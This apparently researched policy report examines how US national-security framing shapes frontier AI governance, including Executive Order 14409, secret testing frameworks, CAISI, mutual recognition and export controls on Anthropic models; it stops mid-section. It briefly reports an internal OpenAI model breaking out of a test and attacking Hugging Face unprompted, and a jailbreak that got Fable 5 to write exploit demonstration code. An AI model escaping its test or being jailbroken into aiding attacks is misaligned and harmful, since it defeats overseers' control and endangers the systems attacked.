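# US National-Security Framing, International Trust and Mutual Recognition in the Governance of Frontier AI

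## What security framing and mutual recognition mean, and which authorities are involved

Frontier AI governance covers the laws, tests and agreements through which governments try to manage the risks of the most capable AI models. No international body is in charge of it. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China each test or regulate models in their own way, and several US states have passed their own laws. Because developers release the same model in many countries at once, one government's findings about a model matter to the others.

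The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the federal government's AI testing centre. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose trained parameters anyone can download. It also tests American models before their release. If CAISI concludes that one of these models is dangerous or safe, officials in Brussels, London, Beijing or Sacramento have to decide whether they have good reason to believe the result, and whether to act on it without repeating the work.

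A regulator in Brussels who receives a reassuring report from CAISI on an American model would want to know how CAISI ran the test and what else CAISI does. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's page under its newest name, lists evaluating models for national-security risks among the centre's tasks. It also lists a duty to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The report may be entirely correct, but that duty gives the regulator a reason to ask for the underlying data.

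In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy raise a similar worry about a proposed industry-funded American standards body. They expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept it as an arbiter of international standards. CAISI is a government office, so their point about industry money does not apply to it, but their point about security does. They argue that a body that examines frontier models will quickly produce sensitive findings, and that it may become an extension of the intelligence services if the government handles this badly.

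A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current level of capability. The definition is loose because that level keeps changing, and lawmakers who needed a fixed threshold have set different ones. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes "systemic risk" once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model. California's 2025 frontier statute sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count by using a secret benchmark, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Foreign regulators can estimate how much computation went into a model, but they cannot check a secret benchmark.

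### Two security arguments

National-security framing means presenting AI policy chiefly as a matter of protecting the state from attack or strategic loss. Audiences can reject this framing. Securitisation is the process by which they come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures.

The standard account of security framing comes from the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. If the relevant audience accepts this, the speaker can take measures that the audience would not tolerate in ordinary politics, such as secrecy or bypassing normal procedure. Without that acceptance, the declaration is only what they call a securitising move. The three scholars sought to explain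 how people come to treat something as a security matter, and deliberately set aside whether the threat is real. They thought that societies usually do better to deal with problems through normal politics.

US policy on frontier models partly fits this account. The speakers are the president and his officials, and the threats are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a Chinese lead in the technology. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice said that the administration was framing model safety as a national-security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy, and that this overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. As evidence, he cited the choice of the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer for the president's new AI task force. That choice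 is weak evidence on its own, though the secret benchmark also supports his reading. The voluntary nature of the testing counts against it, because a test that developers can decline is hardly an exceptional measure.

The audience also matters in this theory. American officials make the case for secrecy mainly to Congress, voters and companies at home. They did not have to convince foreign governments, which would nevertheless have to trust results produced under that secrecy.

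"National security" also covers two arguments for opposing policies. The hazard argument is that a model's dangers give the state a reason to test, secure or restrict it. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are an example. They let the government evaluate models, including in classified settings, before public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the models' full capabilities.

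The race argument is that rules must stay light so that a rival, usually China, does not take the lead. A clear example is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026). It lists among the president's achievements the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for removing "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead in this key technology".

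The same officials use both arguments, sometimes on the same page. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening section and warns of "new national security considerations" a paragraph later. When US officials invoke national security, a foreign official cannot tell from the phrase alone whether more testing or fewer rules will follow.

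### What it means to accept another country's test

Wi-Fi routers have to meet limits on radio interference almost everywhere they are sold, so they are a convenient example for distinguishing four terms that people often confuse.

Harmonisation means that two governments adopt the same rule, here the same limit on stray radio emissions. Each may still insist on doing its own tests of the router. Equivalence is a finding that another jurisdiction's different rules achieve the same protection. In this case the emission limits differ, but one government decides that a router built to the other's limits causes no more interference than one built to its own, and allows it onto its market.

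Under one-way deference, a government accepts foreign rules or test reports without having its own accepted in return. For example, American officials might accept reports from a foreign laboratory while that laboratory's country refuses reports from American ones. Under mutual recognition, each authority agrees to accept defined results or decisions of the other without repeating the work. A European laboratory could test the router against American limits, an American laboratory could test it against European limits, and the authorities would accept both reports. The two governments can keep different rules, but each must trust the other's testers for the results that the agreement names. Recognizing a radio test does not oblige either government to agree that the router is safe from fire.

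That confidence can disappear for reasons that have little to do with measurement. On 13 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, withdrew its recognition of a testing laboratory in Shenzhen. According to D'Attaray (2026), in *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*, the FCC acted because a Chinese state-owned company held 15 percent of the laboratory, and FCC rules require withdrawal at 10 percent. The laboratory replied that its majority owner, a subsidiary of the Swiss testing company SGS, appointed seven of its ten directors and chose the manager who ran it. This did not change the outcome because the rule concerns ownership, not control. Nothing in D'Attaray's report suggests that the laboratory had got a measurement wrong.

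Two weeks earlier, the FCC had voted to block recognition of laboratories in countries that do not recognise American ones (Cole, 2026, *FCC Agrees To Rules Targeting Some Foreign Test Labs*). One decision was based on who owned the tester and the other on reciprocity; neither was based on the accuracy of the tests. Radio emissions are easy to measure, whereas Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations article that frontier models have no settled science of assessment: models outgrow the benchmarks, evaluators do not report uncertainty, and a certificate may not describe a system that has changed since it was issued. A regulator who distrusts a foreign tester of frontier models is therefore much less able to check the results.

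One proposed remedy combines mutual recognition with shared technical evidence and sovereign enforcement. Governments would share test results, documentation and incident data in enough detail for others to judge them. Each government would still decide on and punish breaches under its own law, with no international body above it.

### The authorities

| Authority | Government | What it does about frontier models |
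| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026) | US federal government, Commerce Department | Tests models by voluntary agreement with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | United Kingdom | Tests models by agreement with developers |
| EU AI Office | European Union, within the European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | China | Regulates AI services, alongside several ministries |
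| Attorneys general and other state agencies | California, New York and Illinois | Administer each state's own AI laws |

These bodies have different roles and powers. CAISI and UK AISI are testers that depend on developers' consent, while the EU AI Office and the CAC are regulators with legal powers over companies. An agreement between CAISI and the EU AI Office would therefore be between a testing body and a regulator.

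China has the opposite gap. Lee and Hedlin point out in their Project Syndicate commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that the CAC has recently demanded security tests and safeguards against loss of control, but that China has no specialised, central body like CAISI. Oversight is divided among the CAC, the industry and science ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission and others. Many of the most experienced technical experts work in private research institutes that cannot compel a company to give them access to its best models. It is not obvious which Chinese office the US government should contact if it wanted to exchange test results.

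### How "safety" left the names

The British and American institutes both began in November 2023 as AI Safety Institutes. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, they signed a memorandum in 2024 to share information on models' capabilities and risks, and planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Security was already part of the case for the partnership, with then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo speaking of risks "to our national security or to our broader society".

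The second half of that phrase has since faded. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. On 3 June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI (the date is inferred from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). Lutnick complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but in the same statement he gave the new centre a list of national-security tasks.

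On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order keeps the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, so the legal category did not change. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST confirms the name on the centre's page but does not say when it took effect. A Reuters report of 12 October, carried in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, already used it, so the change most likely came in the two weeks after the order. The government also used the new name in a publication dated 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

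At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, an encyclopedia article, lists the participants as the UK, the US, Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the EU. By the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November, Kenya had joined and Germany and Italy no longer had seats of their own, which left ten members. China was not a member. In December 2025 the members changed the name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

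The American centre's work seems to have changed little with its name. FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology, judged in 2025 that the centre's primary role looked more or less the same after it lost the word "safety". The task lists of 2025 and 2026 are also almost identical, with "SI" in place of "AI". The replacements for "safety" differ, however. The British chose "security", the Americans chose "innovation" and then "super intelligence", and the network chose "measurement". Measurement is probably the easiest of these for governments with different politics to share, and a recognition agreement would also need it.

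### What would count as help or harm

Whether security framing helps or harms international governance depends on which outcome one measures. Four outcomes matter here, and one can improve while another gets worse. For example, a security argument could persuade Congress to fund better testing but also lead the government to classify the results, so that no ally could use them.

Domestic testing capacity means money, staff, access to models and completed work. NIST counted more than 40 CAISI evaluations by May 2026. Six months later, the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Lee and Hedlin put the two budgets at $15 million and nearly $90 million. By either account, the British government spends several times more.

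Exchange of information means that governments give each other technical evidence the recipient can examine. Publication also counts, since every foreign regulator can read a public report. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The halt was either partial or temporary, because on 24 November NIST released the centre's draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using a model, and asked for public comment. Guidance on method is useful to foreign testers, but they still need results on particular models.

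Acceptance of foreign findings, where an authority relies on another's result instead of redoing the test, is harder to observe. It is the strongest evidence of trust when the result is unwelcome. For example, European officials would show more trust by accepting an American finding that a model they had meant to restrict is safe than by accepting an American warning about a Chinese model.

Binding commitments are obligations that carry a legal consequence if a developer or government breaks them, so promises do not qualify. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on finding and fixing safety problems. Lee and Hedlin observed that the accord neither requires the companies to notify a regulator nor sets a deadline for doing so.

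## How security arguments have both advanced and blocked AI rules in the United States

The Trump administration's national policy framework, released in March 2026, aimed to dissuade Congress from overseeing frontier AI development and to override state laws on the subject, according to the security-law site Just Security. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The change probably had several causes, but its timing suggests that the main cause was a single AI model.

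### From a hacking model to a presidential order

The hazard argument tends to follow a fixed sequence in which someone demonstrates a capability, officials describe it as a threat, an agency claims authority over it, and the government gains access to the models. Events between April and June 2026 followed this sequence fairly closely.

In April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

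Officials soon treated this as more than a software problem. Dean Ball, who had helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that Federal Reserve Chair Jay Powell and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called bank leaders to an urgent meeting on the danger to financial stability. He acknowledged that some people doubted Anthropic's account, and a company that calls its own model too dangerous to release is also advertising it. In support of the account, he noted that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft, which could check the claim against their own systems, had joined Glasswing.

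By early May the administration was considering stricter oversight of American models, reportedly because of their hacking abilities (Uren, *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, 2026). Nobody had settled which agency would be in charge. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the blogger thezvi described the Commerce Department as deciding who could use the most powerful model while fighting the intelligence agencies over who should supervise such models.

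That month CAISI, Commerce's own testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, made when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The May agreements extended this practice to more companies but did not give CAISI any power to delay a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

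In May, the White House abruptly postponed the signing of the presidential order after it had already invited leading AI executives, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump said he did not want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

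The security argument about hacking led to a review, which the security argument about losing speed shortened by two thirds. In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay, Leicht credits the technology investor David Sacks with leading the resistance to the draft but thinks Sacks won little beyond a brief delay and the shorter review.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The text that the White House published gives the central decision, whether a model is a "covered frontier model", to the director of the NSA, the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The secret benchmark behind the decision assesses advanced cyber capabilities, and the order does not mention one for biological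 or chemical weapons. An article in Lawfare named biology as the first field in which a model might next cause the kind of alarm that Mythos caused, but a model dangerous only in biology could pass the order's test unnoticed.

A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". These partners are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that the government helps to choose and that receive the model early. The 30 days run up to this early release, which may come before the public release. For example, if a developer plans to give a model to banks on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 2 August, two months before the public's.

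All of this is legally voluntary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the dangers. It added that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

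The scheme may not be voluntary in practice. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the two months after the order, which included a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. De Mooy thought the process had no legal basis beyond government pressure, and that the companies had probably decided resisting would hurt them more than complying. Leicht drew the same lesson and doubted that any sensible developer would again release a frontier model without asking first. If companies can't decline the test in practice, the scheme is closer to the exceptional measures of securitisation theory than the order's wording suggests.

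Political conflict makes refusal even riskier. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk shortly before Mythos appeared, and Anthropic sued. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute told a reporter that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

### The framework that the White House kept secret

Trump gave officials 60 days to write the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Under the order, the benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. The official said the White House did not have to broadcast everything unclassified.

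The next day, people briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks but does not clearly define either phrase (*Scoop*, 2026). While a model is under review, its developer would keep it in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several agencies, including the NSA, would take part in the review.

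The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. This is odd if hazard is the only concern, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall the model. The White House has not published its reasons, but one possible reason is a wish to keep American open models competitive with Chinese ones. The exclusion may also reflect the fact that the strongest models were closed at the time, though this would explain it less well, because by June *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) already argued that open models were catching up.

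The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Smaller developers did not know where the thresholds were or who counted as a trusted partner. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the arrangement. CBS News found in September that neither the government nor a developer had to disclose the results of a review, or even that one had happened. The public's information about the review of OpenAI's Astra model came from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said OpenAI had submitted the model and called the process productive.

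On 13 October, when the framework was still unpublished, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published the framework by early December.

Security review does not require this degree of secrecy. De Mooy accepts that examining frontier models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. She points to export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades, the government published the limits, such as key lengths and processor performance, so that companies could work out their obligations, but it kept its assessment methods secret. Developers can design models to fall just below published limits, as De Mooy acknowledges for thresholds based on computing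 power. That is a reason to update the limits, but it does not explain why the White House also withholds the existence, length and outcome of reviews.

### The race argument, at the United Nations and in the White House Accord

Officials can use the race argument against a federal agency, a state legislature or an international body. In September 2026, Trump used it at the United Nations to oppose global control of AI. His position rules out an international regulator but not mutual recognition, which would leave American authorities in control of American AI.

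At home, the same preference shaped the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits, and says such commitments can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. For example, a court deciding a negligence claim might ask why a developer had no auditor when its competitors did.

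The accord initially lacked a timetable. On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls against models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

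The accord reflects the hazard argument in that its controls address models that behave dangerously, but it is voluntary, which suits the race argument. Outsiders will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but a foreign regulator will learn little about the models unless someone publishes the auditors' findings.

### Would fewer rules make the country safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) calls the race argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight would remove. Abiri agrees that AI has serious security implications, but he rejects the three premises that he thinks must hold for deregulation to deliver security: that a lead gained through speed will last, that rules slow developers considerably, and that racing ahead without safeguards leaves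 the country safer on balance.

He argues that a lead would not last, citing an overall performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But a lead of a few months in one dangerous capability can be valuable, and the Glasswing companies used such a period to look for flaws in their own software. More fundamentally, Leicht thinks that a government in control of advanced chips and the best models could use them to monitor and slow everyone else, which would make the past speed of catching up a poor guide to the future.

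Rapid catching up is also a problem for Abiri's own remedy. If foreign developers can match American models within months, American rules keep a dangerous capability out of circulation only for months, unless other countries adopt comparable rules. His evidence therefore supports international coordination more strongly than domestic regulation alone.

Abiri's argument that well-designed regulation often helps innovation is weaker, because much of the research concerns environmental rules, as his notes acknowledge. One review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is good evidence that regulation need not be ruinous, but it is of little help in judging the effects of holding back a finished AI model. A 90-day hold would use up a quarter of a twelve-month lead but three quarters of a four-month lead, so anyone who thinks the lead matters should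 worry more about a delay when the lead is short. Abiri can reply that such a short lead is not worth protecting, and the disagreement is then about how much a government can do with a few months.

Events in 2026 supported Abiri's last premise most strongly. An American company built Mythos, and Leicht describes how an internal OpenAI model, without instructions, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Staying ahead of China did not protect Americans from either danger. But Abiri overstates the point when he writes that only regulation can meaningfully suppress cyber risks, because Glasswing, a private programme, set out to repair software without any new rule.

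Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race lowers risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which somebody has to act. They cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr as a model. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. They say elected representatives, regulators and experts settled such limits in the United States, even during the Cold War. AI has no agreed limit, and in their view companies and AI-safety organisations have used the supposed race with China, and speculative fears of extinction, to set the limits themselves.

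This argument works best for weapons and critical infrastructure, the systems that mainly interest the two researchers. The Pentagon already has standards for acceptable risk there, so officials who approve a language model under looser tests lower an existing threshold. Nobody had agreed on a threshold for general-purpose models that companies sell to the public, so security language could not lower one, though it could keep anyone from setting one.

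Executive Order 14409 partly confirms Khlaaf and Myers West's fear, because the NSA director sets a threshold in secret, without a vote or a public consultation. But they expected technologists to take over the decision, and the order gives it to an intelligence official. Crossing the threshold also brings more scrutiny to a model. The threshold measures capability, so it determines when officials should examine a model. The order does not specify how much danger they would accept after examining it.

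Khlaaf and Myers West also treat warnings of catastrophe and talk of a race as working in the same direction, but in the spring of 2026 the two conflicted. The warnings led to the review, and the concern for speed cut it from 90 days to 30.

### Who should hold the power

The best argument for security framing is that it describes some of the dangers accurately. Mythos could find flaws in software on which banks and governments depend. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its Five Eyes intelligence partners, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Security agencies also have hacking experts, secure places to test dangerous models and secret knowledge of what attackers can already do. A new civilian regulator would need years to build up the same resources.

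Even when a danger is real, the best response is open to debate. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that governments should invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse, before they restrict what companies can release. It suggests that officials find it easier to justify intervening against a few AI companies than doing the slow work of preparing everyone else. Executive Order 14409 includes some of both approaches, since it also set up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes.

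*A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen and Fidler, 2026) argues that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. The bills before Congress illustrate the problem, since their sponsors are responding to similar dangers but would give power to very different people.

| Bill | Who would hold the power | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
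| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Democrat, and Moran, Republican) | The Secretary of Homeland Security could slow or halt frontier models | Pending in the House |
| Kennedy's "kill switch" bill (Republican) | Private actors would hold the power to shut a model down | The Senate blocked it in September |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, Democrat, and Obernolte, Republican) | The Commerce Department and independent auditors | Trahan is rewriting it, possibly without Obernolte |

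The choice between a cabinet secretary, a developer and an auditor depends on whose mistakes would be worse and who could correct them. Calling AI a cybersecurity risk does not help a legislator answer those questions. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors did make an argument about such questions when they said AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

Leicht accepts that the risks are real and expects security agencies to gain control whatever their critics say. But he worries that early access to models gives officials a way to intervene that no law has granted them. An agency can delay a model without banning it by taking longer over its tests and returning a call on Monday instead of Friday. Secrecy strengthens the agency's position, because outsiders without clearances cannot show that they know enough to take part. He proposes three counterweights: a continuing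 role for civilian agencies, legislation such as the FRONTIER Act, and independent evaluators who can test models better than the NSA.

The evidence for this is mixed. Leicht expected early pressure to fall on open models, but the framework explicitly exempts them after release. The review involves several agencies, and the White House added the Commerce Secretary to the order's consultations between the May draft and the signed version. Power has so far gathered in the executive branch as a whole more than in its intelligence agencies. Leicht's point about an option to delay releases without legislation is better supported, since the restricted rollout of GPT-5.6 took place before the framework existed.

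Congress could still limit that discretion, and the November elections made it more likely to try. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict, and would expand safety incident reporting. House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse unless reintroduced.

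A veto is the main obstacle. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding one takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would therefore need at least 11 Republican senators and, on the lowest count of their House seats, 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that whistleblower protection, incident reporting and perhaps kill switches could attract such majorities. Londono, the Cato analyst who feared that the access decisions would be misused, hopes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the prospect of a veto will push Congress towards lighter rules.

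The annual defence bill is another route for AI rules because Congress treats it as essential. By 1 December, members were trying to add limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China, with support from the leaders of both parties in the House. Rivalry with China is the reason for the proposed strict rules on American chip companies, though it usually serves as a reason for light rules on American developers.

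### What the security framing added

States have been able to pass AI rules without a national-security framing. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, seven months before Mythos, and New York has its own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. Legislators in both states worried about catastrophic misuse, but they argued mainly from public safety and transparency. The public also seems to support AI rules without the security label. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

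The race argument has not been enough to stop rules either. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said was needed to keep the United States from losing the race to China. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Many senators also cared about states' rights and protecting children online, so the vote did not test the race argument alone, but it does show that fear of China could not outweigh those concerns for almost any senator.

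National-security arguments from people who want strong rules can also threaten state laws. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, not the states, must act decisively because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. If Congress overrode state laws without agreeing on strong federal rules, developers would face fewer obligations than before.

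The administration's own change of course is the best evidence of what led to the order. Ball says that the risk of expert AI hacking figured prominently in the Action Plan of July 2025, so officials were already describing the danger in security terms. Yet the administration was still discouraging federal oversight in March 2026. Anthropic then announced Mythos, which demonstrated the capability, and Trump signed the order about two months later. Alarm at the capability therefore explains the timing better than the security framing does.

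The security framing probably mattered more to whether this administration could act on its alarm. President Biden's order of October 2023 had "Safe" as the first word of its title, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 resemble tasks in the revoked order. Describing the work as security allowed Trump to restore parts of that order without conceding that Biden had been right about safety. This is an inference from the sequence of events, since no official has given it as the reason.

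Security law also gives presidents powers they can use without waiting for Congress. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a national-security statute from 1950, to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. In that respect it was more compulsory than the security order that followed it. The new order is distinctive because its threshold is classified and the NSA director decides which models meet it.

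## How US security controls affected allied governments' trust

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a government licence. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that kept model testing voluntary. Commerce's restriction made no exception for allies, so their response is some of the best evidence of how American security controls affect friendly governments.

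Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. It offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

### The letter and its legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement covered any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

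Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Officials feared that the two models would reach such services, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. But Lutnick applied the licence requirement worldwide, so Anthropic needed the same licence to serve a hospital in Toronto as to serve a Russian intelligence unit. Mayer Brown called this reach unprecedented.

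It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A user in Paris who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the weights, the trained parameters needed to run the model. The Commerce Department told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.

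Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply, known as the distillation argument, weak. Engineers can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made similar objections in a lawsuit against the order.

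The legal dispute matters to allies because, under Mayer Brown's broad reading, the letter would cover almost any AI service that a foreigner uses over the internet. Commerce could then end a foreign government's access to an American model by writing privately to its developer. The foreign government could not have learned this from the published rules, which suggested the opposite.

### The evidence behind the order

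Lutnick's letter did not include the technical evidence. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that officials had told the company only verbally about a possible "jailbreak", a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

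Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and reported that all of them, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back on sale. But it named the models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so anyone who had the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

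Anthropic gave a different account of CAISI's view, writing that CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts can both be true, since CAISI may have reached its view after 12 June, or officials may have thought that even a small gap in strong safeguards was too dangerous. However, statements from an export-control official and a company under investigation for a security flaw are poor substitutes for CAISI's own report. Without that report, a foreign regulator cannot tell whether the testers supported the order.

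### Who lost access, and for how long

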